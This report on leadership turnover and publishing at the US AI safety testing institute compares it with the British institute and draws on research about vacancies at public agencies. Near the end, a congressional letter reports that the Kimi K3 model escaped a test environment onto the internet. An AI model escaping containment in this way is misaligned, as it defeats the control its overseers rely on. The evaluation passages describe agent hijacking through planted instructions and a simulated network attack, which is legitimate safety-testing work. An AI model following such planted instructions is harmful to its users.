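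According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a legal battle with the administration, having told the Pentagon that it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also says the administration pushed Burns out over his ties to the company.

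The two accounts disagree about whether Burns had started, but are otherwise compatible. Only the Post's gives a motive, which is believable because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security". It is odder that anyone had to find out where Burns worked, since it was on his LinkedIn profile. Most likely the department knew and didn't mind, and the White House checked only after the choice was made. If so, the White House has an informal veto over a post that the Commerce Secretary formally fills.

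A Senate hearing would have brought up Burns's employer before he took the job, but waiting for one might have left the post empty for many more months, as happened at NIST.

Chris Fall was a safer choice for the administration than the outsider he replaced, because the Commerce Department already knew him. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had spent more than three years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Immediately before his appointment, he was advising the deputy commerce secretary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

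Fall resigned on 20 July, about three months later. The department confirmed his departure but did not explain the circumstances, according to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. A spokesperson for Trump declined to comment (Quartz, 2026).

In Axios' *Scoop*, an unnamed Commerce official said that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. This could be true, since the department had needed somebody quickly after Burns and Fall was close at hand.

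But the department's April statement called Fall "the next Director", praised his scientific leadership and didn't suggest that his appointment was temporary. Raman had been NIST's director for 20 days when Fall resigned, so he either began looking for a successor almost at once or started before he took office. If the department had planned a short appointment from the start, it still had no successor ready after three months.

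A third version appears in a letter about the institute's leadership that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, sent to the department in August. Khanna (2026) cites public reports that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall, but offers no evidence of his own, and asks the department to respond by 1 September. The claim about Burns matches what several outlets had found. The evidence about Fall is much thinner, and it is safest to say that he resigned for reasons nobody has made public.

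Straight Arrow News counted Fall as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, but it named only Burns and Fall. The unnamed chief may be Kelly, who had left 17 months earlier, or someone who ran the institute in between with little publicity.

Arvind Raman became acting director when Fall left. He was dean of engineering at Purdue University before joining NIST, according to NIST (2026). The Senate confirmed him as NIST's director on 18 May 2026, and he took the oath six weeks later. ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) lists his research fields as atomic force microscopy, human biomechanics and electronics manufacturing. He has experience running a large technical organisation but does not specialise in testing AI models.

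Raman also directs NIST, so he can't give the institute all his working hours, as a full-time director could. The institute's $10 million is about half of one per cent of NIST's $1.85 billion budget, but he surely gives it a much larger share of his time, since the White House and Congress care about it. One advantage of his dual role is that the institute's head no longer has to persuade a separate NIST director.

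In July the department expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks". The post was still empty on 9 November, when Euronews published *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026). On 24 November, 18 weeks after Fall resigned, the institute's page on the NIST website named no director. The page lists only a media contact, so the absence of a director's name is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the news reports.

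NIST and the institute have also rarely had permanent heads at the same time. Kelly worked under a confirmed NIST director for almost all of her year. Since Trump returned to office, both posts have had permanent heads only from 30 June to 20 July 2026. For most of 2025 and early 2026, neither did. A temporary head of NIST was then responsible for an institute without an announced director, and anyone who wanted to defend the institute inside the Commerce Department had little authority to do so.

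### The British record

Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who sold his Anthropic shares, has been the British institute's most visible and longest-serving leader. He became chair of its forerunner in June 2023 and was still chair in May 2026. He kept the post through a change of governing party, although ministers could have replaced him at any time.

The directors have changed more often. The first was Oliver Ilott, a civil servant who had worked in the prime minister's private office. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, followed as interim director in 2025. By 30 November 2026 there were two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed that day's letter to the prime minister. It is unclear exactly when or why each change happened.

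De Zoete advised Rishi Sunak on AI in Downing Street and now helps to run the British institute under a prime minister from the opposing party. Such an appointment would be surprising in Washington, where Burns lost the American post, by most accounts because of a former employer. A British minister might dislike a candidate's past just as much, but would have to bypass a hiring process that is supposed to ignore politics.

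Having two directors may also make the next departure less disruptive, because the one who stays already knows the staff, the companies and the unfinished work. But the two can disagree, and outsiders may not know which of them makes the final decision.

Leung was never the institute's head, but her move also changed its leadership. On 23 September 2026, the Cabinet Office announced that she would step back from her two full-time roles at the end of the month "due to personal circumstances". While vice-chair, she would also hold a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Narayan credited her with building the institute into a world leader.

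Moving from chief technology officer to vice-chair presumably means working far fewer hours, even though the new title sounds like a promotion. A chief technology officer in a body like this decides what to test and how, and settles technical arguments between teams, while a vice-chair mostly gives advice. The government promised to appoint a new AI adviser to the prime minister "in due course", but its announcement did not name a new chief technology officer.

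Britain gave a reason and a date for the change, and continued to receive Leung's advice. It gave only a week's public notice, though colleagues probably knew earlier. Fall's resignation, by contrast, came with no public notice, and Burns barely had time to start the job.

### How much of the time each institute had a permanent head

The share of time each institute has had a permanent head is a simple way to compare the two, but it depends a good deal on who counts as permanent.

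If a month counts as filled when somebody held the post for more than half of it, the post was filled for 15 of the 37 months from November 2023 through November 2026, or 41%. Kelly held it for 12 of those months, from February 2024 to January 2025, and Fall for three, from May to July 2026.

| Who counts as head of the US institute | Months out of 37 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly only, treating Fall as temporary | 12 | 32% |
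| Kelly and Fall | 15 | 41% |
| Kelly, Fall and Raman as acting head | 19 | 51% |
| The same, plus an unannounced acting head from February 2025 to April 2026 | 34 | 92% |

The last row could be right, though it may seem generous. Somebody was presumably approving work and signing forms during those 15 months. If that person had the title of acting director, the institute has nearly always had a head but has lacked a permanent one.

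Counting Burns's four days would add less than half a percentage point to the share in any row that leaves them out. Including him has a much larger effect on directors' average tenure, which falls from about seven and a half months for Kelly and Fall alone to about five months for all three.

The main figure includes the first three months, even though no new institute has a director on the day ministers announce it. Leaving them out raises the figure only slightly, from 41% to 44%.

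The change of president matters far more. The institute had a permanent director for 12 of the 15 months up to January 2025 (80%), but for only three of the 22 months from February 2025 (14%), assuming Fall's appointment was permanent. If the Commerce official was right that it was always temporary, Fall's exit looks more orderly, but the administration's overall record looks worse because the second figure drops to zero.

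The British figure depends on how long Beaumont was interim director, which is uncertain. If it was six months, the UK institute had a permanent director for 31 of 37 months, or 84%. If it was a year, the share falls to 68%. The share would fall to the American 41% only if the interim period had lasted 22 months, and it can hardly have been that long, since Beaumont started in 2025. Counting interim directors raises the British share to 100%, provided there was no gap between directors. Counting Hogarth, the chair, as the head would also give a high figure, but the directors are the fairer comparison because the chair doesn't manage the institute.

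The American and British institutes have, however, had similar numbers of departures. The American institute has lost two directors since 2023, or three with Burns. Britain has changed its director at least twice, from Ilott to Beaumont and then to the present pair, and has also lost its full-time chief technology officer. A study that counted only departures would miss most of the difference between the two institutes. Somebody took over when a British director left, whereas the American post had no permanent holder for more than 14 months after Kelly left, and was vacant again after Fall's three months in it.

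## What research on other public bodies says about leadership turnover

The American institute has lost about as many directors as the British one, but its top job has been vacant for much longer. Research on other public bodies suggests that vacancies are a bigger problem than changes of leader. In studies of US federal agencies, long vacancies are associated with lower performance ratings, while changes of leader are associated with no clear difference or slightly higher ratings. Brazilian schools got worse after political turnover, but the new local governments had also replaced many headmasters and teachers.

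AI safety institutes are too few and too new for a statistical study of leadership turnover, so the closest available evidence comes from other public bodies.

### How turnover could harm a technical agency

The case against turnover rests on four premises:

1. The head has knowledge and working relationships that a successor can't simply take over.
2. Until a permanent successor arrives, an acting head avoids commitments that will take years to carry out.
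3. Staff put less effort into plans that the next head may drop, and some of them leave.
4. Outsiders stop relying on the agency's promises, because the next head may not keep them.

If all four are true, an agency that keeps losing its head will do worse work, and long projects will suffer most.

Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, give the example of Kathleen McGettigan, a career official who ran the US government's personnel office for about half a year in 2021 until the Senate confirmed a director. The office had a long-standing backlog of retirement claims because its staff processed every claim by hand. Automating the work would have taken years and required the cooperation of hundreds of other agencies, so McGettigan could not have seen the project through. Her staff knew that the next director might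 prefer to hire more clerks, and Congress was unlikely to pay for a plan whose author was about to leave.

Everyone in this example behaves sensibly, so a more talented acting head would not have solved the problem.

Only the premise about the head's knowledge concerns the departure itself, and the others are mostly about the wait for a successor, so an agency that replaces its head within a week should avoid much of the harm. But a permanent head may not stay long either. In data on Donald Trump's first term, confirmed heads of US agencies had served 21 to 22 months on average, compared with 10 or 11 for acting heads. Elizabeth Kelly and Chris Fall, the US institute's two directors, both left well before 21 months.

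### The case for changing the head

Keeping an agency head who is bad at the job for the sake of continuity is a mistake. A new head can drop a failing project without having to admit they were wrong to start it. Elected governments also need a way to change what agencies do, and they usually do this by appointing new heads.

Even a vacancy can help an agency. Richardson and colleagues point out that acting heads are often career officials who know the agency well, and may be more capable than the appointees they replace. Staff may also get more done while the post is vacant if the last appointee meddled in their work. O'Connell, a legal scholar who studies temporary leaders, concludes that they generally hurt performance and accountability but sometimes bring expertise that an agency needs.

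Supporters of political appointments also argue that a head whom the president trusts can win an agency money and attention. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, defended President George W. Bush's right to make many appointments, arguing that appointees have a vital role that most career executives "would not relish playing". The argument about trust is plausible for an AI safety institute, since the White House may ignore a warning from a director it distrusts.

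These arguments are compatible with the four premises. Losing a bad leader can help an agency even if the wait for a replacement hurts it, so evidence is needed to tell which effect is larger.

### Appointees, career managers and time in the job

*Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) compares political appointees with career managers by matching 614 federal programmes, each graded from 0 to 100 by the Bush administration, to the 245 officials who ran them. For each grade, budget examiners and agency officials answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about the programme's purpose, planning, management and results. Results counted for half of the grade.

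| Kind of manager | Average months in the job | Had worked in the bureau before | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career official | 38 | 71% | 70 |
| Appointee confirmed by the Senate | 20 | 25% | 64 |
| Other political appointee | 17 | 37% | 59 |

Appointees tended to run larger and more expensive programmes, which could explain some of the difference. After Lewis adjusted for programme size, cost and type, appointees still scored five to six points lower. This modest gap is about enough to move a programme from the 5th percentile to the 10th.

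The findings on managers' backgrounds are more relevant to turnover. Managers who had worked in the bureau before scored about five points higher, and scores were about two points higher for each extra ten months in the job, up to seven to ten years. Management experience in business or elsewhere in government made no measurable difference. This supports the premise about knowledge and suggests that much of what a good head knows is specific to the agency.

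The result for time in the job is less reliable than the gap between appointees and career managers, because it shrank when Lewis allowed for differences between departments. The grades may also be politically biased, since a Republican administration gave them and programmes that began under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower.

Some evidence supported the other side. Managers who had worked in Congress or the White House scored 13 to 14 points higher on the part of the grade that covered a programme's purpose and design. They were apparently good at turning political wishes into a clear plan, but they had no such advantage in the scores for planning, management or results.

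Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, repeated the analysis with all 1,016 graded programmes and looked separately at appointees from the president's campaign or party. Programmes run by these appointees scored 9 to 13 points lower than those run by other appointees, which scored about 5 to 7 points lower than those run by career managers. But the campaign and party group contained only 16 managers, so a few bad ones could have produced much of the gap.

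Gallo and Lewis also had survey evidence on whether the grades were meaningful. Only 44% of career officials who had taken part in the grading thought the scores reflected real differences between programmes at least sometimes, while 37% thought they rarely or never did. That is a poor result for a measure that several studies depend on. When Gallo and Lewis kept only the agencies whose officials mostly trusted the scores, the gaps between kinds of manager remained.

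Another of Lewis's findings, that programmes score higher when their managers serve fixed terms, did not hold up under this check. The advantage was 11 to 12 points in the 2007 study, which seemed to show that protection from dismissal helps. In the larger set it was about five points, and it disappeared among the more trustworthy scores.

Both studies compared different programmes at the time of grading, and neither followed an agency through a change of head. They therefore show which kinds of manager tend to run well-graded programmes, but not what happens in the months after a manager leaves.

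### Long vacancies and frequent changes

At any given time, 30% or more of the leadership jobs in US Cabinet departments lack a confirmed appointee, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Recent Academic Research Confirms Detrimental Effects of Leadership Vacancies* (2024).

*Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (Piper and Lewis, 2022) criticizes researchers for often confusing vacancies with turnover. During Trump's first term, the Department of Veterans Affairs had four secretaries, counting acting ones, but the post was vacant for only about four months. The workplace safety agency had one leader for the whole term, but its top post counted as vacant throughout because the Senate never confirmed anyone.

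To separate the two effects, Piper and Lewis used a 2020 survey in which senior federal officials rated how well their own agency carried out its mission, on a scale from 1 to 5. They averaged the ratings for each of 77 agencies and compared each average with the number of months the agency had lacked a confirmed head since January 2017.

Each year of vacancy was associated with a rating 0.07 to 0.13 points lower. An agency without a confirmed head for the whole three and a half years scored 0.25 to 0.46 points lower. The standard deviation of the agencies' ratings, a measure of their spread, was 0.49, so this difference was between about half and one standard deviation. Piper and Lewis use the top of that range when they summarise the effect of a vacancy lasting three to four years as about one standard deviation. The number of leadership changes had no clear effect.

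In the same survey, officials at agencies with longer vacancies were less likely to agree that their agency was investing in its future, which fits the idea that acting heads avoid long commitments. They were also less satisfied with the agency, but its sense of urgency did not clearly drop, so staff under an acting head may be unhappier without working more slowly.

The evidence also supported the premise about outsiders. Officials in agencies with long vacancies reported less help from political appointees and congressional committees in getting what the agency needed. The estimate for the White House was in the same direction, but it was so imprecise that it is only weak evidence.

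Because people may be poor judges of their own agency, Richardson and colleagues used ratings from officials elsewhere in government who worked with the agency or were likely to know it. They had 4,555 ratings in all, and their main analysis covered 125 agencies. Each year of vacancy was associated with a rating about a fifth of a standard deviation lower. A drop of that size would move an agency from the middle of a ranking of 100 to about 58th place.

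Most of the decline came early. When the analysis let the effect change over time, the rating fell by roughly 0.3 points in the first year, nearly 0.2 in the second and less than 0.1 in the third, on a scale from about −2 to 1.4. Staff and outsiders probably get used to a temporary head who stays and start to treat that person as the real head.

Among agencies with equally long vacancies, those with more changes of leader received higher ratings. Each additional leader was associated with a rating about 0.1 points higher, enough to offset seven or eight months of vacancy. This does not show that agencies should change their heads more often. Piper and Lewis suggest that a string of confirmed leaders may be a sign of political support, since someone has to care enough about an agency to keep finding new heads. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every departure does serious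 damage.

The two vacancy studies are not independent. Both used the 2020 survey, which only 9% of recipients completed, and both covered a single president's term. Officials may also have rated an agency lower because they knew it had no permanent head. A study of another administration could easily find a smaller effect.

### When the staff change too

The clearest evidence that political turnover can cause harm comes from Brazil, where mayors control most primary schools and can appoint many of the staff. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares towns where the ruling party barely lost an election with towns where it barely won. Luck largely decides such close races, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be similar.

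Where the party in power changed, pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. In an earlier version of the paper, Akhtari and colleagues estimated that this difference was about a third as large as the gains from some of the most successful education reforms, such as smaller classes.

A year after the election, the replacement rate under new governments was 28 percentage points higher for headmasters and 11 points higher for teachers. The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers less education, but this did not explain the whole fall in scores. Staff also reported less teacher training and less collaboration, so the disruption itself probably contributed to the decline.

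In the same towns, schools outside the mayor's control had no such rise in replacements and no fall in scores, so a local recession or a rise in crime is unlikely to have been responsible. Total spending did not fall either, and the effect was similar whether the new party was on the left or the right.

Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results with only minor computational differences, so a simple calculation error is unlikely. But Gallegos examined the same elections, so the replication doesn't show whether the result would hold in another country.

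Akhtari and colleagues mention a study of American cities which found that a change in the mayor's party had no effect on crime rates. They think this is consistent with their own finding, because political turnover should do harm only where politicians can also replace the staff. This seems right, but policing and schooling differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence for it.

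*Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet, 2024) applied the same close-election method to national elections held around the world between 1946 and 2018 and found that a change of government improved several measures of a country's performance. Duarte's summary for Harvard counts more than 2,400 elections in the data and lists gains in economic performance, human development and the quality of democracy. One explanation is that new leaders try harder because they still have a reputation to build.

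This study is good evidence that turnover is not always bad. It is less relevant than the Brazilian study to a testing agency, because a national government can change economic policy after an election, while the new head of a small technical body mostly inherits its tasks and budget. Together, the two studies suggest that a new leader can be useful, but that replacing the people who deliver a service harms the service.

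### Reverse causation and confounding

If an agency loses three heads in two years and its work gets worse, the departures may have caused the decline or resulted from it. Ministers dismiss the heads of failing agencies, and good candidates avoid those jobs. This reverse causation can make turnover look harmful even if it has no effect.

The Brazilian study deals with reverse causation well. Voters are more likely to throw out a party that runs bad schools, so comparing all towns would mislead. The study instead compares towns where the ruling party barely won or barely lost, and bad schools can't explain which of those happened. The American vacancy studies can't rely on chance in this way. Piper and Lewis checked whether agencies with less skilled workforces under President Obama went on to have longer vacancies under Trump, and found no clear link. That is mildly reassuring, but with so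 few agencies, they could easily have missed a real link.

Another problem is confounding, in which a third factor affects both an agency's leadership and its work. A new government may replace an agency's head, cut its budget and change its mission in the same month. If the agency then publishes less, an observer who looks only at the leadership change will blame it for a decline that the budget cut and the new mission may have partly or entirely caused.

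Presidents also choose where to put their weaker appointees. Hollibaugh and colleagues (2014) found that Obama was more likely to put politically chosen appointees in agencies that were not on his agenda. Such agencies might perform badly because the White House neglects them, whoever runs them. Lewis also considered whether presidents pick appointees who want certain programmes to fail. Bush's appointees had most reason to run down programmes that Democrats had created while controlling both Congress and the White House. But when Lewis left those programmes out, the performance gap between appointees and career managers grew.

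Researchers can adjust only for factors they have measured, such as an agency's size or whether it handles a presidential priority. Piper and Lewis calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to explain about 26% of the remaining variation in both vacancies and ratings to remove the effect they found entirely, but only a little over 5% to make it statistically indistinguishable from zero. Political neglect could plausibly reach the lower figure.

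Economists who study central banks sometimes treat frequent changes of governor as a sign that the bank depends on the government. On this view, turnover is partly a result of that dependence. A government that can replace a governor at will can probably also dictate interest rates, and the bank's decisions might be just as political if an obedient governor stayed for ten years.

All of this applies to the US institute, where Kelly left in early 2025, after a change of president and before the institute's tasks were rewritten. Fall's departure in July 2026 is a somewhat better test of the effects of turnover because the president and the task list stayed the same, although by several accounts the White House was taking a larger part in running the institute.

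### What this predicts for a body of a few dozen specialists

A long vacancy would probably harm an institute's plans more than its routine tests. An acting head can approve a two-week evaluation of a new model about as easily as a permanent head can, but will find it harder to start a three-year research project, negotiate a new kind of agreement with a company or persuade a well-paid engineer to join for four years. If the American studies are a good guide, this sort of work should decline within the first year.

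The effect of leadership turnover on overall performance would probably be too small to see in a single institute. A fall of a fifth of a standard deviation per year can be detected across 125 agencies, but one institute's output can change by more than that if a company releases two models in the same month. A collapse after a director leaves would therefore suggest that something else had also changed.

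Losing testers should matter more than losing the director. In Brazil, the damage came when people inside the schools were replaced, and testers hold most of the technical knowledge in an institute of about 30 people. Losing ten engineers would leave such an institute worse off than losing only its director, even if it also gained an excellent new director.

The findings also suggest that a successor from inside the institute would do better at first than a distinguished outsider. In Lewis's study, previous experience in the bureau was one of the few parts of a manager's background associated with better grades. The outsider might be better at dealing with politicians, which matters more at an institute whose main job is to warn them.

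There is some reason to expect competent appointees. A study of 1,307 of Obama's early appointments found that small, professionally run agencies working on issues on the president's agenda tended to get better-qualified people with fewer political connections (Vanderbilt University, *Obama appointments studied for patronage*, 2014). The US institute fits that description quite well, and both Fall and Arvind Raman, the acting head, had already run large technical organisations.

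The comparison is weak in several ways, most obviously in size. The average agency in Piper and Lewis's data had about 34,000 employees. The head of a 30-person institute probably knows all the staff and deals with the AI companies personally, so the institute loses more knowledge and more relationships when that person leaves than a department does when its Cabinet secretary resigns. But 30 people can agree on what to do next in a single meeting, without waiting for a new head.

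The American studies also measured vacancies in posts that need Senate confirmation, which the director of the US institute does not. They argue in part that confirmation gives agency heads authority that acting officials lack, and the institute's director never has that authority. Richardson and colleagues matched each agency to the nearest Senate-confirmed post, which for the institute is the director of NIST. By that method, the institute's leadership would count as vacant from January 2025 until Raman took the oath in June 2026, and as filled since then, even though the director's post at the institute has been empty since July.

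It is also unclear whether AI companies react to a vacancy as members of Congress do. The survey covered support from politicians, who control an agency's money, but an AI safety institute also depends on companies that can refuse it access. A company might hesitate to share an unreleased model if it doesn't know who will be in charge next year. Yet Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the US institute in May 2026, weeks after Collin Burns lost the top job within four days of getting it. They may have cared more about their relations with the government than about who ran the institute.

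Delay probably does more harm in AI than in most government work. If an acting head puts off automating retirement claims for a year, the task will be much the same a year later. But if a test for a dangerous ability is built a year late, companies may release several generations of models before anyone can measure that ability. None of these studies covers an agency whose subject changes that fast, so their estimates may be too low for an AI safety institute.

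## What the US institute produced under each leadership

The US institute published at least 15 model evaluations and guidance documents between July 2024 and November 2026. It published slightly faster after its director resigned in July 2026 than before. Its only long gap in publishing, about eight months, came in 2025 after its first director left, but by then a new president had taken office and his administration was redefining the institute's role. The models it writes about have changed much more than its pace of publication. It published tests of American models in 2024, and every model it has publicly evaluated since then has been Chinese.

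### The list of publications

This list covers model evaluations and formal guidance, including drafts. It leaves out agreements, workshops, blog posts and statements by the international network of institutes. Including them would change the total somewhat.

| Date | Publication | Head of the institute |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | First draft of guidance on preventing misuse of AI models | Elizabeth Kelly |
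| November 2024 | Test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the UK institute | Kelly |
| December 2024 | Test of OpenAI's o1, with the UK institute | Kelly |
| January 2025 | Second draft of the misuse guidance | Kelly |
| September 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek's models | None announced |
| November 2025 | Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking | None announced |
| Early 2026 | Draft guidance on benchmark tests | None announced |
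| Early 2026 | Report on the statistics of model tests | None announced |
| Early 2026 | Report on monitoring AI systems after release | None announced |
| 1 May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chris Fall |
| 17 July 2026 | Evaluation of GLM-5.2 | Fall |
| 23 July 2026 | Evaluation of Kimi K3, with the UK institute | Arvind Raman (acting) |
| 17 September 2026 | Evaluation of GLM-5.3 | Raman (acting) |
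| October 2026 | Guidance on AI incidents, with the National Security Agency | Raman (acting) |
| 24 November 2026 | Draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps its users | Raman (acting) |

By coincidence, the institute published two evaluations in each period of leadership, although the periods differ greatly in length.

| Period | Months | Evaluations | Guidance | Publications a month |
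|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| No announced head | 14½ | 2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Fall | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Raman, to early December 2026 | 4½ | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |

The institute has published more than twice as fast since April 2026 as it did before, under one director who served briefly and one part-time acting director. The increase probably has more to do with model releases and staffing than with the leadership changes. Chinese companies released several strong models in quick succession between April and August 2026, and the institute evaluated them as they came out. It also had about 30 staff by then, compared with about a dozen in late 2024.

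Counting by publication date can also credit a report to the wrong head. The institute tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, mostly or entirely before Fall took over, and published the results in Fall's second week. It published the Kimi K3 results three days after Fall resigned. Counting each evaluation under whoever was in charge during most of the testing changes the totals to two for Kelly, three for the long vacancy, two for Fall and one for Raman. The totals are so small that moving two reports is enough to change the pattern.

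### From unreleased American models to Chinese ones

Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute early access to new models for the two joint tests of 2024, which covered hacking, biology and software development. The testers wanted to know whether each model was more dangerous than those already available.

In September 2025 the institute compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that their censorship was a possible risk to users and to national security. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Two months later the institute tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot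 AI. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

By 2026 the institute was measuring the gap between Chinese and American AI models in months. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

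To get such a figure, the institute uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who took different exams. The method estimates each model's ability from which tasks the model solved and how hard they were, and puts all the models on one scale. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time. The testers can then find when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score.

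CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has the fullest account of how the institute tests a model. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. The testers did so on their own cloud servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that their copy worked properly. They ran nine capability benchmarks and also tested the model's security and safeguards.

ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a faulty copy of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch that repairs it. The model must work out how an attacker could use the fault and build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points. GPT-5.5 earned 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%, both with some of their safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores.

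The institute also checked Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of two recent Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 was 12 percentage points behind Opus 4.8. On the institute's own private test, it was 19 points behind and also did worse than the older Opus 4.6. One likely reason for the larger gap is that developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or not, but not to problems they have never seen. A government tester that keeps its problems secret can therefore give buyers information they won't get from a company's announcement.

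The results for safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it didn't refuse any of ten tasks that simply asked it to build an attack. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it while it was working as an agent, and it appeared harder to hijack than other Chinese models. The institute published these good results along with the bad, which is some evidence against the fear that its reports on Chinese models are propaganda.

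Some of the work on GLM-5.2 has little to do with safety. Three of the nine capability benchmarks are high-school mathematics contests, and the background section covers Z.ai's revenue and stock market value. This fits the institute's task of assessing international competition, and a trade official would probably find it useful. But the institute has 30 people, so this work leaves them less time to study weapons risks.

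The evaluation of Kimi K3 was narrower and faster. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to make it downloadable by 27 July. The American and British institutes published their joint findings on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model on the UK institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

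One success in ten shows that the model can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network on its own. Real networks can be harder, since nobody defended the simulated one and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Still, companies had a few days' warning before anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards.

The institute's guidance changed less than its evaluations. The 2024 drafts were about preventing misuse, and most of the later documents are about testing well. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* requested comments on a draft about benchmark tests by the end of March 2026. The statistics report addresses a common mistake in reading scores. A model that gets 80% on a fixed list of questions might do better or worse on other questions of the same kind. According to ExecutiveGov, the report treats performance on the list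 and performance on similar questions as separate measures, and recommends a statistical model for estimating the latter. Research on other agencies suggests that slow, technical work like this would suffer during a vacancy, but the institute published the report after about a year without an announced head.

The change in leadership is more likely to have stalled the misuse guidance. The institute released the second draft in January 2025, weeks before Kelly left. NIST's incomplete list of the institute's updates shows no final version almost two years later. A permanent director might have finished it, but a new administration that disliked the word "safety" had its own reasons not to.

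### The publishing halt

In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* said the Journal had cited unnamed sources, and described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see.

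President Trump had signed the order on 2 June, giving tasks to the Treasury Secretary and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. A month earlier, the White House had been considering a formal government role in vetting every new model before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the institute's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

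If the institute stopped publishing altogether, it did not stop for long. It published its GLM-5.2 evaluation on 17 July, 11 weeks after its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation. The previous winter it had published no evaluations for about five months, and nobody reported an order to stop then. The cover date suggests that the institute finished the GLM-5.2 report on 8 July, but the text includes a stock market value from 17 July, so somebody was still editing it on the day of release. Officials may have held the report for review, or NIST may normally take nine days to release one.

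*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute published its evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The institute published the incident guidance in October. The Associated Press wrote on 8 November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the institute "has stopped publishing its research", which is not literally true. The GLM-5.3 evaluation is still its last public evaluation, and its most recent publication of any kind is the draft in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

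The AP's claim is closer to the truth if it refers only to dedicated evaluations of American models or to assessments of Chinese censorship. The institute last published a dedicated evaluation of an American model in December 2024, 18 months before the June order. The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation assessed Chinese censorship, but the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports did not.

The institute clearly continued testing. In July 2026 it published scores for several American models with reduced safeguards, a form ordinary customers can't get. American testing bodies also received Mythos 5.1 in September. By May the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, but only five of the reports listed above had come out. Some reports cover more than one model, so the two figures may not count the same thing, but most of the institute's testing was plainly never public. A sudden collapse in unpublished testing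 would therefore be hard to detect from the list of publications.

### Questions from Congress

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked about the halt on 30 June, earlier than the August date the AP gives for the questions from Congress. He wrote to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the two White House officials reportedly helping to manage the institute, and urged that it resume publishing. The letter, published by Senator Budd's office (2026), links the reported halt to the executive order of 2 June. Budd argued that more research from the institute would help American developers compete, and sent copies to the Commerce and Treasury secretaries and the director of the NSA, according to Budd (2026).

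Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna asked four sets of questions:

1. What justified the White House's removal of the institute's leaders, the removal of documents about testing agreements, and the blocking of the institute's reports?
2. How would the department respond to the weak safeguards in Kimi K3, which had reportedly escaped from another organisation's test environment onto the internet?
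3. How would it measure the risks of Chinese models while the institute had no permanent director?
4. Would the institute test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship?

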